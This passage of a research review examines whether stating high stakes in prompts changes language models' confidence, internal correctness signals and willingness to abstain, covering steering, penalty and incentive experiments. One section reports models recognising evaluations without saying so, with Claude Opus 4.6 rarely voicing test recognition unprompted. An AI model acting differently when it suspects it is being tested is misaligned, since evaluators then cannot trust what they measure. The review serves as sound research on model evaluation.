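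The table shows the change in that score. The first column compares the safety-critical line with the practice line, without steering. The second compares adding the risk direction with subtracting it. The third comes from a test on SimpleQA in which the researchers added all six directions at once.

| Model | Safety-critical line | Risk direction | All six directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | −0.15 | +0.02 | −0.23 |
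| Qwen3 14B | −0.29 | +0.01 | −0.07 |
| Qwen3 30B | +0.12 | −0.12 | +0.20 |
| Qwen3 235B | +1.30 | +0.49 | +0.07 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.30 |

Most responses scored around 2, so many of these changes are small. In the 14B model, the probe identified the safety-critical framing 88% of the time, yet responses to that framing scored as slightly less cautious. The model's activations contained information about the framing, but this did not lead to the expected increase in caution, at least on this measure.

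Steering along the risk direction clearly increased caution in only one of the five models, the 235B one, and the paper doesn't report how many questions that result is based on. In the 30B model, the average score was 2.45 without steering, 2.83 with the direction subtracted and 2.70 with it added. Both changes made the responses look more cautious, whereas adding and subtracting a direction that controls perceived risk would be expected to have opposite effects. The differences could be noise, since the test used only 16 questions. A vector of length 1 may also be too small to have much effect, so the weak results don't rule out an effect from a larger one.

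The effect of steering on accuracy is unknown. For perceived risk, Li and colleagues report that the 30B model solved 14 of the 16 problems (88%) without steering, but not how many it solved with the direction added or subtracted.

The accuracy gains that the paper highlights in its introduction come from steering along other directions. The 14B model solved 38% of the questions without steering, 44% with the vector for higher self-assessed capability added, and 25% with it subtracted. The paper's reported gain from 25% to 44% compares adding the vector with subtracting it, while adding it gained one question out of 16 over no steering. Steering the 30B model towards giving a quick answer also gained one question, and steering it towards higher self-assessed capability lost one.

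#### Adding all six directions at once

Li and colleagues give more weight to the joint test, which also used 16 questions. They reasoned that if the six states are independent, adding all the directions together should raise all six scores, including the caution score. In the 30B model, five of the six scores rose.

If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least five of a model's six scores would rise about 11% of the time, and the chance of this happening in at least one of five models would be 44%. These figures are rough because the scores depend partly on the same features, such as length and headings. Across all five models, 16 of the 30 scores rose, close to the 15 expected by chance. The caution score rose in only two models. The test adds little to the case for six independent states.

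In one sample, the 30B model was asked when the computer scientist Gordon Plotkin won an achievement award for work on programming languages. Without steering, its 739-word response suggested 2001 and hedged repeatedly. With all six directions added, its response was 53 words long and gave 2001 without hedging. Plotkin won the award in 2010, so the steering removed the hedging but didn't correct the error.

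Li and colleagues found less hedging across all 16 examples, but they don't report accuracy for this test either. The joint vector included directions for expertise and brevity as well as risk, so the drop in hedging can't be attributed to any one of them. The result does show that a model can express less doubt about its answers even when an intervention includes a push towards "higher risk".

### A direction that makes advice more hesitant

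A simpler experiment produced the expected change in tone. In *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, Cahyono and Subramanian (2025) averaged the activations in a middle layer of Qwen 2.5 7B separately for 50 high-stakes and 50 low-stakes prompts. They used the difference between the two averages as their high-stakes direction.

They added this vector to the model's activations on low-stakes prompts and subtracted it on high-stakes ones, at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times its original length. They report that adding it made responses more cautious and hesitant, with more disclaimers and words like "carefully", while subtracting it made responses more confident and directive. Larger multiples had stronger effects.

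The paper didn't measure accuracy, and its prompts would have made that difficult. The main set of questions asked for advice about break-ups, careers, having children, moving abroad and investments, and questions like these have no answer key. The paper also describes responses becoming more hesitant and gives a few examples, but it doesn't count how many did.

Those examples raise doubts about what the vector contains. In one, a user asks whether to go for a 20-minute walk or do some stretching. The normal response compares the benefits of each. With the vector added, the response is a warning to think about long-term financial goals before buying a new laptop. This is more cautious, but it doesn't answer the question. The vector may represent the subject of money as well as the stakes, since some of the high-stakes questions were about investments.

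Subtracting averages has this weakness whenever the two groups contain different questions, because anything that differs between the groups, including topic and difficulty, ends up in the vector. Li and colleagues found a related problem even with matched questions. When they computed the average difference for each of their six states, a single direction accounted for 68% to 97% of the variation among the six. They interpret that direction as a general signal that someone has modified the prompt.

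Even a clear result wouldn't settle whether these signals track accuracy, because a direction that makes every response equally hesitant doesn't help users decide which responses to distrust.

### Whether a stakes signal carries information about error

A perfect detector of the framing would give the same score to every question with the safety-critical line, so its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones on those questions would be 0.5.

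Pooling answers from the two framings can make a detector appear to have some information about accuracy when it only detects the prompt's opening line. Suppose a model answers 100 questions under each framing and gets 80 right with the practice line and 90 right with the safety-critical line. A detector that gives 0 to every practice prompt and 1 to every safety-critical prompt has an AUROC of 0.5 for identifying right answers within each framing. Across all 200 answers, its AUROC is 0.60, because more of the right answers come from safety-critical prompts. Researchers therefore need to calculate AUROC separately for each framing.

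In practice, stakes probes are imperfect, and their scores vary from question to question in ways that could be related to the model's errors. Outside controlled experiments, high-stakes questions may also be harder on average, in which case a stakes probe would predict some errors by picking out difficult topics. The text-only classifier of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did something similar without access to the model's activations.

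Li and colleagues' closest comparison of stakes with self-assessment is the angle between the directions for perceived risk and self-assessed capability. The cosine was between −0.04 and 0.02 in all five models, so the two directions are nearly orthogonal. But the capability probe's labels are based on whether the model was told that it is a mathematical expert or a small model that often makes mistakes, not on whether its answers were correct. The probe may be detecting those descriptions rather than any assessment of the problem.

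McKenzie and colleagues compared stakes with deception by Llama 3.3 70B, using GPT-4o's stakes ratings instead of probe scores. Deception increased with stakes in some datasets and showed no clear relationship in others. It decreased in one dataset, where the model had to decide whether to tell an auditor about a possible rule violation. Deception isn't the same as an honest mistake, but these results give no reason to expect high stakes to be a reliable sign of bad output in general.

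Researchers could test this directly by running a stakes probe and a correctness probe on the same answers under both framings, then checking whether the stakes score helps predict errors once they know the correctness score. They could also add the stakes direction to the model's activations and see whether the correctness score changes, and whether it changes more for wrong answers than for right ones.

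Until someone finds such a link, it makes sense to treat stakes and uncertainty as separate inputs to a decision. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) does this in a system that decides when a model working with images and text should ask the user a question. It points out that a model can hesitate between two harmless phrasings, or commit confidently to a dangerous assumption. At each reasoning step, the system therefore combines two scores between 0 and 1:

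u = 0.5 × uncertainty + 0.5 × risk

The model asks a question if u reaches 0.65. A completely uncertain step triggers a question only if its risk score is at least 0.3, which avoids needless questions about harmless choices. A step with the maximum risk score likewise triggers a question only if its uncertainty is at least 0.3, so a model that is confidently wrong won't ask, even with a perfect stakes signal.

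## What happens to confidence and accuracy when rewards and penalties change

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether a correctness probe or output confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones when the same questions are asked at two levels of stakes. Researchers have instead changed the rewards and penalties in prompts and recorded what models wrote, including their answers, abstentions and stated confidence.

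In the largest of these experiments, accuracy and stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty for errors rose. A rational system's confidence should stay the same, but it should abstain more often, and the abstention rate also stayed almost the same. These results are only indirect evidence about internal signals, because a model can state the same confidence while its activations change.

### Penalties from 0 to 100

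The most direct experiment on penalties is RiskEval, which Wang and colleagues built around the points scheme described earlier. They varied λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, from 0 to 100 and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. They told the model that it was "a careful expert test-taker", gave it the scoring rule, and asked for its best answer and a numerical confidence level. They didn't mention the threshold λ/(1 + λ), so the model had to work out when to abstain.

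They tested ten models from 2025, five closed and five open-weight, on three sets of questions. Humanity's Last Exam has questions at the frontier of expert knowledge, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and GSM8K has the school mathematics problems described earlier. They used all of GPQA Diamond and a fixed sample of 128 questions from each of the other two sets. One model call produced the response, another extracted the answer, the confidence and any decision to abstain, and a third graded the answer.

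As the penalty rose, average confidence, accuracy and the abstention rate all stayed nearly flat. On Humanity's Last Exam, no model's average confidence at penalties of 10 or more differed by more than 0.017 from its average across all penalties. (The overall average includes the high penalties, so the gap between low and high penalties is somewhat larger than that.)

In their abstract, Wang and colleagues criticize the models for not being "cost-aware" when they state their confidence, but in an appendix they call it desirable that stated confidence stays stable when penalties change. The appendix's view is more convincing, because a larger penalty provides no information about whether an answer is right.

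An abstention rate that stays flat as the penalty rises is harder to defend. At λ = 10, a model should answer only if its confidence is above 0.91, and nine of the ten models averaged below that on Humanity's Last Exam. If they had acted on their stated confidence, they would have declined a large share of the questions.

To compare scores across penalties, Wang and colleagues divide the average number of points per question by 1 + λ. For a model that answers every question with accuracy a, this gives:

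normalized score = (a − (1 − a)λ) / (1 + λ) = a − λ/(1 + λ)

A model with 39% accuracy would therefore score 0.39 − 0.91 = −0.52 at λ = 10, and −0.60 at λ = 100. The score at λ = 10 is equivalent to losing about 5.7 points per question. Abstaining on every question would score 0.

They also calculated the score each model would have received if someone had withheld every answer whose stated confidence fell below the threshold. The table gives the results for Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The fourth column is the share of questions on which the model's decision to answer or abstain agreed with the threshold.

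| Model | Mean confidence | Calibration error (ECE) | Decisions that fit the threshold | Score, own decisions | Score, threshold imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.888 | 0.499 | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.847 | 0.726 | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | 0.580 | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 0.479 | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.907 | 0.841 | 15% | −0.853 | −0.169 |
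| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.772 | 0.786 | 27% | −0.842 | −0.185 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.847 | 0.741 | 18% | −0.795 | −0.115 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 0.875 | 0.846 | 37% | −0.862 | −0.295 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 0.761 | 0.474 | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next-Thinking | 0.935 | 0.816 | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

Every model would have lost fewer points if the threshold had been imposed. Wang and colleagues conclude that models have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it.

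The first prompt may not have made clear how the models should use their confidence. To test this, Wang and colleagues tried a second prompt with explicit instructions to use confidence to decide whether to answer, and to abstain if it was too low. Abstention rates and scores barely changed. Both prompts included the instruction to "provide your best answer", which may have encouraged answering, but the second made it quite clear that abstaining was allowed and sometimes better.

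On GSM8K, it is mostly reasonable for the abstention rate to stay flat as penalties rise, because a model that is nearly always right and nearly always confident has few answers to withhold, even at a penalty of 10. GPT-4.1-mini had an average confidence of 0.997 at the high penalties, and 96% of its decisions already fitted the threshold. Imposing the threshold raised its score only from 0.001 to 0.006.

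### How useful the stated confidence was

Stated confidence was very poorly calibrated on Humanity's Last Exam, which is reason to question the claim that it was useful. Gemini-3-Flash averaged 89% confidence, with an expected calibration error of about 50 points. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its accuracy was about 39%. GPT-4.1-mini averaged 91% confidence, and its figures imply an accuracy of about 7%.

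All ten scores in the table's last column are also negative, so imposing the threshold still did worse than declining every question. The rule is optimal only if the confidence figures are accurate, and here they were far too high, with too many wrong answers given confidence above 91%.

The improvement from imposing the threshold is also weaker evidence than it appears, because on questions this hard almost any rule that withholds more answers will improve the score. Gemini-3-Flash answered nearly everything, and 40% of its decisions fitted the threshold, so the threshold would have kept about 40% of its answers. Keeping 40% at random would have given a score of about 0.40 × −0.517 = −0.21, compared with −0.169 when they were chosen by stated confidence.

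Most of Gemini-3-Flash's improvement therefore came from answering less often, and little came from choosing better answers. For GPT-4.1-mini, the same calculation gives −0.13 for random choice and −0.169 for choice by confidence, so using its confidence may have made the selection worse than random. These estimates are approximate because they combine several penalties and assume that the models almost never abstained.

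Gemini-3-Flash's stated confidence still helped to rank its answers, even though it was much too high. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy as they removed the least confident answers, then averaged it over all possible cutoffs. If confidence is unrelated to being right, this average equals the model's overall accuracy. For Gemini-3-Flash the average was 0.533, well above the overall accuracy of roughly 0.39 implied by its calibration figures.

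Calibration was much better on GPQA Diamond, an easier set. At penalties of 10 or more, Gemini-3-Flash had an average confidence of 0.945 and an ECE of 0.066, and applying the threshold raised its score from −0.063 to +0.007. Only two other models reached a positive score this way. GPT-5-nano scored 0.000, probably because the threshold withheld almost all of its answers.

A model can score higher by answering even when its stated confidence implies that it should abstain. At the high penalties on GSM8K, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 81%, although it was right on nearly every problem. Imposing the confidence threshold would have withheld most of its answers and lowered its score from 0.005 to 0.002.

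The stability of the ranking is more encouraging. On Humanity's Last Exam, no model's average accuracy over all cutoffs differed by more than 0.019 between the full range of penalties and the high ones. If a model's confidence relates to accuracy in the same way at every penalty, someone could correct it once, using ordinary questions, and then apply whatever threshold the stakes required. The correction might need refitting for each subject, since the error was much larger on Humanity's Last Exam than on GPQA Diamond.

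The one noticeable exception was Qwen3-Next-Thinking on GPQA Diamond, where the measure was 0.831 across all penalties and 0.760 at the high ones. The model's accuracy also seems to have fallen by several points, which would lower the measure even if its confidence ranked answers equally well. The lower value therefore isn't clear evidence that the penalty made its confidence less informative.

### Why stated confidence can't stand in for an internal signal

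Wang and colleagues describe their results as showing that "internal uncertainty estimates" are invariant to risk. They didn't read activations or output probabilities, though.

Stated confidence could stay the same when penalties change for reasons unrelated to any internal estimate. A model might have learned from its training data that people usually state confidence levels such as 85% or 90%, and repeat those figures whatever the penalty. A correctness probe on the same questions might show that the internal signal had fallen or no longer separated right answers from wrong ones.

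*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. It used probes to detect whether a model was reasoning from corrupted input, and the probes picked up errors that stated confidence missed. The paper argues that, in the models and task it studied, stated confidence worked as a yes-or-no check on whether the output looked plausible. If so, stated confidence could stay the same as the penalty rises, because the penalty doesn't make an answer look less plausible.

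The failure to abstain also has more than one possible explanation. If a model's internal estimate were even higher than its stated confidence, answering would be consistent with that estimate, though the estimate would be badly wrong on Humanity's Last Exam. If the internal estimate were lower and more accurate, the model would be failing to use better information than it reports. Measuring activations could distinguish these cases in the five open-weight models that RiskEval included.

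### Praising caution or praising confidence

In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (2025), Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues changed which style of answer they praised in the prompt, whereas RiskEval changed the penalty for an error. They tested GPT-OSS-20B on exact mathematics problems, such as converting a number to another base or finding the day of the week for a date. In one prompt they praised the model for hedging when it was uncertain, and in the other they praised confident, concise answers. They ran each prompt 24 times at a medium reasoning setting and 24 times at a high one.

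At the medium setting, accuracy was 62.5% under both prompts. At the high setting, it was 79.2% (19 of 24 runs) when the prompt praised caution and 66.7% (16 of 24) when it praised confidence. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about half the time if the prompts made no difference, so the experiment gives no good evidence that they changed accuracy.

The model hedged in three or four of every 24 responses (12.5% to 16.7%) with praise for caution, compared with one in 24 with praise for confidence. Ahmed and colleagues also counted wrong answers given without hedging, which they call wrong-but-confident errors. The model made four of these errors with praise for caution and eight with praise for confidence.

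A model can give fewer confident wrong answers without making fewer mistakes, because a wrong answer no longer counts as confident once the model adds "I may be wrong." This would still help users, since a hedge gives them a reason to check the answer. To know whether the model had become better at identifying its errors, we would need to compare the share of wrong answers it hedged with the share of right answers it hedged.

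The experiment also didn't change the stakes in the sense used here. Praising the model for hedging is close to telling it to hedge, whereas a penalty leaves the model to determine when hedging or abstaining is worthwhile. The change in style therefore shows that GPT-OSS-20B follows cues about tone, but not that it becomes more careful when errors carry a larger penalty.

The caution prompt also led to about 550 more characters of hidden reasoning. This extra reasoning could explain any real gain at the high setting, even if self-assessment did not change. At the medium setting, accuracy was the same under both prompts despite the extra reasoning.

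### Promises of money and threats of punishment

Users have long shared prompts that offer a chatbot a tip or threaten it with punishment, hoping to get better answers. If such prompts worked, rewards and threats would affect accuracy without adding any information about how to do the task.

A large experiment found no such effect on average. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work for pay, including adding three numbers, counting the zeros in a grid and solving a small Sudoku. One prompt told the model that there was no payment for good performance, and another promised a bonus of $0.50 for each correct answer.

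Each model did each task 20 times under each prompt, for 3,680 runs per prompt. Average accuracy was 68.1% without payment and 68.6% with the bonus. When the prompt also told the model to act as a human participant, accuracy was 68.6% in both cases. Accuracy was 68.5% with a neutral prompt that mentioned neither payment nor people.

Some p-values in the paper's tables exceed 1, which is impossible, but the averages are informative without them. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference between two prompts would be about 1.1 percentage points, so the bonus is unlikely to have produced an average gain of more than about three points.

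An average could hide models that improved and others that got worse, so Belotti and colleagues compared each model on each task. The differences were consistent with random variation. Most were within 10 percentage points, or two answers out of 20, and the same model often improved on one task and declined on another.

They explain the result by arguing that a language model has no effort to adjust, because each query triggers a fixed computational process. This is too strong. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, but it can generate more or fewer tokens before it answers, and many of the models in the experiment reason in writing. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, reasoned for longer when the prompt praised caution.

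The design gave the models little room to benefit from extra reasoning. Accuracy was already 90% or more on four of the eight tasks without any incentive. All the models had a limit of 2,048 output tokens, including reasoning, and longer responses counted as wrong. A model that reasoned for longer on a Sudoku because of the bonus could therefore have failed by exceeding the limit. The result is better evidence about short tasks than about problems that a model can work on for a long time.

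Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of incentives in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. Five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, received short messages before tasks in programming, writing, summarization and reasoning. One message promised $1,000 for success. Others threatened punishment, appealed to guilt, or told the model that its effort would make no difference.

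Before each task, the model rated its motivation from 0 to 100. Promises, threats and encouragement all raised the ratings, and discouraging messages lowered them by more. When the model chose between two tasks, offering money or threatening punishment for one task made the model more likely to pick it.

Performance followed the ratings less closely. Discouraging messages consistently made responses shorter and worse, but rewards and threats affected models differently and didn't consistently improve responses. Nahum and colleagues had another language model grade the responses on qualities such as completeness, creativity and attention to detail, so their results reflect how good a response seemed more than whether a factual answer was correct.

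The motivation ratings show how easily a prompt can change a model's statements about itself. A prompt that mentions a $1,000 reward makes a high rating likely, since people in the training data who expect a large reward usually describe themselves as motivated. Stated confidence could change in the same way if a prompt strongly suggested how confident a careful or expert speaker would sound. In RiskEval, changing only the number of penalty points did not have this effect.

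None of these incentives gave the model a reason to abstain, because a bonus for right answers with no penalty for wrong ones makes guessing worthwhile whatever the chance of success. The results provide some evidence about effort and accuracy, but not about whether a model can raise its threshold for answering.

### Stated stakes and real ones

Unlike a participant in an economics experiment, a language model doesn't actually receive the bonus or lose the points. If changing the stakes has no effect, it might therefore mean that the model did not detect them, that it detected them but treated them as fictional, or that it had not learned to adjust its decisions to them.

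McKenzie and colleagues used probes to detect high stakes from Llama's activations. Their result makes the first explanation less likely, at least for situations described in ordinary language. It is less clear whether models represent a change from λ = 1 to λ = 10 in the same way, because both prompts describe a test and differ by only one number.

Fictional stakes don't fully excuse the failure to abstain in RiskEval. A model that followed the scoring rule would decline more questions as the penalty increased, even if it didn't believe that anyone would suffer. A vague warning such as "Errors have consequences" includes no scoring rule, so whether the model believes it may matter more.

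Penalties during reinforcement learning are closer to real stakes than penalties described in a prompt, because they change the model's weights. A model penalized for errors in training might behave very differently from one that only reads about a penalty, so experiments with prompts alone can't show how the trained model would respond.

### When a warning looks like a test

High-stakes wording may also change what a model infers about its situation. It would be odd for a real user to write "This is safety-critical. Errors have consequences." before a school mathematics problem, so a model might infer that someone is testing it and respond to the test rather than to the stated danger.

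Models often recognize tests even without such a warning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that on 34.5% of questions from MMLU, a public multiple-choice exam, and 43% of questions from TruthfulQA, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned in its written reasoning that the prompt looked like a test question. It did so on 7.5% of conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots.

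Models may not always mention this recognition in their written reasoning. The same paper cites a UK AI Security Institute comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified an evaluation 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned the evaluation unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11% for Opus 4.5. Searching responses for phrases like "this is a test" would therefore be a poor way to rule out this confound.

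A single line in the prompt can have a large effect on how often a model recognizes an evaluation. The researchers trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognized one. On IFEval, a set of tasks about following instructions, the sign appeared in 2.8% of responses with a system prompt that only named the model. Adding a statement that the interaction was an evaluation raised this to 51.4%. On WildChat conversations, which aren't tests, the same addition raised the rate from 14.8% to 62.1%. A warning about stakes is a weaker cue than an explicit statement, but it might have some of the same effect.

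Test-like wording can change responses even when the stakes stay the same. In another part of their study, Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B math problems with either exam-style instructions or a casual request for the answer. The exam-style version led to about 300 to 360 more characters of reasoning. Accuracy was 2 points higher at the medium setting and 12 points higher at the high setting, with 50 runs in each condition. The 12-point difference is about as large as the one they found between praise for caution and praise for confidence.

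RiskEval is less exposed to this problem because its prompt describes the model as a test-taker at every penalty. Test recognition therefore can't easily explain a difference between λ = 1 and λ = 10. With this framing, though, the results may not apply to a real user who asks about a dangerous dose of medicine. Test recognition could more easily explain a difference in Li and colleagues' comparison of a safety-critical line with a practice line, because the practice line sounds more like a classroom exercise and the safety-critical line more like a real job or an artificial warning.

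### Gains, losses and identical odds

A penalty is a loss, and models respond to wording about losses even when the odds are the same. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 240 scenarios about medical treatment, investments, careers and legal disputes. They gave each scenario four chances of success, from 20% to 80%, and described each chance once as a gain, such as "80% chance of success", and once as a loss, such as "20% chance of not succeeding". The model had to recommend the action, advise against it or say it was uncertain.

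The recommendation changed between the two descriptions in 32.4% of cases. Direct reversals between yes and no were rare, at 0.6%. Nearly all the changes were to or from "uncertain", and the most common was from "uncertain" with the gain wording to "no" with the loss wording. GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation most often, in 63% of cases, and Qwen3-VL-235B least often, in 22%.

Zhang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with three models and found that responses differed much more between the two wordings than between repetitions of the same wording, so random variation doesn't explain most of the difference. When they restated the probabilities in a standard form, the share of recommendations that changed fell from 34% to 7%.

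With the loss wording, the models also rated risk 0.29 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5, and their confidence in their recommendations 0.35 points higher. Human readers agreed that the responses presented the action as riskier, but how certain the responses sounded to them did not differ significantly, so the higher confidence ratings were not clearly reflected in the text.

An experiment on stakes could confuse the effect of loss wording with a response to the size of a penalty. Suppose one prompt sets a ten-point penalty for a wrong answer and another mentions only a one-point gain for a right answer. The first prompt has both a larger penalty and loss wording, so either could explain a change in confidence.

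Researchers could separate the two by writing the same stakes in terms of gains. Adding λ points to every outcome leaves all the differences between outcomes unchanged:

| Outcome | Loss wording, λ = 10 | Gain wording, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +1 | +11 |
| Abstaining | 0 | +10 |
| Wrong answer | −10 | 0 |

With the gain wording, answering is worth 11p points on average and abstaining is worth 10, so the model should answer if p is above 10/11 (about 0.91), the same threshold as before. If a model abstained more with one wording than the other, it would be responding to the wording rather than the stakes. RiskEval used the loss wording at every penalty above 0, so the wording stayed fairly constant, but its results don't show how the models would behave with the gain wording.

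### The same answer with a different confidence

Another problem with output confidence is that it changes with the text around the question. Kim and Kang (2026) measured how large this effect can be in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. They took answers that five open-weight models had already given to questions from four public datasets and calculated the probability of each answer's tokens after different prompts, correcting for answer length. They kept the answer, the stated confidence and the label for right or wrong fixed.

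One prompt contained only the question and the word "Answer:". The other was the original prompt, which asked for the model's best guess and the probability that it was correct. The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, so a model could look very unsure or quite confident about the same answer.

Token probabilities also distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones better after the original prompt than after the bare question. Their average AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, with an increase in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.702, so researchers who used the bare question would conclude that stated confidence was the better guide to accuracy, while those who used the original prompt would usually favor token probabilities.

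Kim and Kang found that adding an instruction to give a short answer changed the difference in AUROC between stated and token confidence by 0.172, while moving the word "Answer:" changed it by only 0.019. The instruction may have had the larger effect because a bare question leaves the form of the answer open, so the model splits its probability between a short answer such as "Astana" and the openings of longer ones.

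A safety warning also changes the instruction, which might make a full sentence more likely than a one-word answer or lead the model to begin with an explanation. Output confidence would then fall even if the model favoured Astana over Almaty as strongly as before. If the warning affected the form of some answers more than others, even the AUROC could change.

The effect would probably be smaller in most experiments on stakes than in the comparison with a bare question. When two prompts both asked for a short answer and only one also asked for confidence, AUROC shifted by an average of 0.050 and ECE by 0.113. A shift of 0.050 in AUROC is still large enough to matter if the expected effect of the stakes is small.

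When Kim and Kang gave models an answer and asked only for the probability that it was correct, the models' stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones. It also depended on how the correct answer was written. A warning that led a model to write "Astana, formerly Nur-Sultan" instead of "Astana" might therefore change its stated confidence through the wording alone.

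### What a direct test would need

An experiment on an open-weight model could use existing methods to avoid most of these problems. Researchers would ask the model the same multiple-choice questions at λ = 1 and λ = 10, wording the penalties both as losses and as smaller gains. They would also include a control sentence of similar length, unrelated to consequences. If the control changed the internal signal as much as the higher penalty did, the change would come from the extra text rather than the stakes.

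To test whether an internal signal still tracks accuracy when the penalty rises, researchers would fit a correctness probe at the lower penalty and apply it unchanged at the higher one. They would not refit it, because a new probe might predict accuracy from a different direction in the model's activations even if the original signal had stopped working. They would also measure output confidence on the same questions to see whether the probe adds any information beyond it.

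A reading at the last token of the prompt would test whether the stakes alone change the signal, before the model does any further work. For a reading after the answer, the researchers could supply the same answer at both penalties, as Kim and Kang did. Otherwise, the signal could differ simply because the model chose better answers at the higher penalty. The drawback is that the model might not have chosen the supplied answer itself under the new prompt.

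The test would also need far more questions than RiskEval used for two of its three sets. With 128 questions, half of them answered wrongly, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.8 is about 0.04, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.75 would be hard to distinguish from noise. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.014. Comparing results on the same questions at both penalties would usually make the test even more sensitive.

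## Whether models act on their own uncertainty

Some experiments show that models' confidence can have a large influence on whether they answer, even though models in RiskEval declined hardly any more questions at high penalties than at low ones. When a prompt urges models to be careful, they tend to decline the questions on which they are less confident, and adding a vector to a model's activations can change its abstention rate by tens of percentage points.

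However, the answers models withhold in these experiments are often not much worse than the ones they give. Telling models which threshold to apply works with some models and wordings but not others.

### Declining questions after a general warning

Kumaran and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment, in four phases. They took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA and turned them into multiple-choice questions with four options. A smaller model wrote the three wrong options, one of which was always unrelated to the question. (For a question about who won an engineering award, it was "Golden Gate".)

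In Phase 1, each model had to choose one of the four options and reply with a single digit, without written reasoning. The researchers took the probability of the chosen digit as the model's confidence. They corrected it by temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same constant before the softmax, and chose the constant that gave the best calibration on another 1,000 questions. Phase 1 had no option to abstain, so this measure couldn't reflect a decision to abstain.

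In Phase 2, the same questions came with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt included a false warning that some questions might have no correct answer, and the advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry". It didn't mention points, penalties or a threshold.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They also tested Llama 3.1 70B but excluded it from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. The results therefore apply to models that abstain fairly often when a prompt encourages them to, and can't show how common such models are.

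| Model | Right, no abstain option | Abstained in Phase 2 | Right among answers given | Right among answers withheld (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57% | 50% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 77% | 66% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71% | 59% |

The last two columns follow from the reported shares of right, wrong and declined answers. For Gemma and Qwen, the paper gives slightly higher accuracy on answered questions than those shares imply. The final column assumes that a model would have given the same answers in both phases.

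All four models withheld answers that were less accurate on average than the ones they gave, but only by 7 to 13 points. DeepSeek declined to answer four fifths of the questions, and about two thirds of the answers it withheld would have been right.

Kumaran and colleagues then used logistic regression to test how well Phase 1 confidence predicted abstention in Phase 2. If p is the probability that GPT-4o abstains, the fitted equation is:

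log(p / (1 − p)) = 2.75 − 4.87 · confidence

GPT-4o abstains about 78% of the time at 30% confidence and about 24% of the time at 80% confidence. Its threshold, where it is equally likely to abstain or answer, is 56% confidence. (The paper reports 77%, which doesn't fit the coefficients it gives for this equation.) The threshold is about 38% for Gemma, 68% for Qwen and 74% for DeepSeek, so the models responded to the same warning with very different thresholds.

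A model might instead decline questions because they are hard for everyone, because little has been written about them, or because of their topic. The researchers tested these explanations by adding each question's difficulty, a measure of how closely Wikipedia articles matched it, and a numerical summary of its text to their analysis. In GPT-4o, confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these on whether the model declined.

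Even so, confidence left most of the variation in GPT-4o's decisions unexplained. The equation above has a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 0 means confidence doesn't help predict abstention and 1 means it predicts abstention perfectly.

### Steering confidence in Gemma

In Phase 3, the researchers tested whether changing a model's confidence changes how often it abstains, using only Gemma 3 27B. While Gemma answered 500 questions, they added or subtracted, at several strengths, the confidence direction described earlier. They had built that direction from other questions, on which Gemma either strongly or weakly favoured its answer over abstaining.

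Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. These figures are averages over steering at layers 30 to 40, one layer at a time.

Accuracy on the answered questions changed much less, from 59.2% with low-confidence steering to 53.7% with high-confidence steering. If steering didn't change the answers, about 51% of the additional ones were right. Steering along this direction strongly affected Gemma's decisions but did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

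Kumaran and colleagues also asked whether the steering changed Gemma's confidence or the rule that turns a given level of confidence into a decision. They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Their main intermediate variable was the gap between the probabilities of the best real option and the abstention option.

One unit of steering widened this gap by about 0.11, and each one-unit increase in the gap lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 5.15. Multiplying the two gives an effect of about −0.55, which is 67.1% of the total effect of −0.82. Changes in the decision rule accounted for another 26.2%. The researchers conclude that steering worked mainly by shifting confidence from abstention to the real answers.

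I think this is weaker evidence than it looks. Gemma always chose the most probable of the five options, so it abstained exactly when the abstention option was more probable than every real answer. The intermediate variable is the change in the gap that determines this choice, so it is unsurprising that it explained most of the effect.

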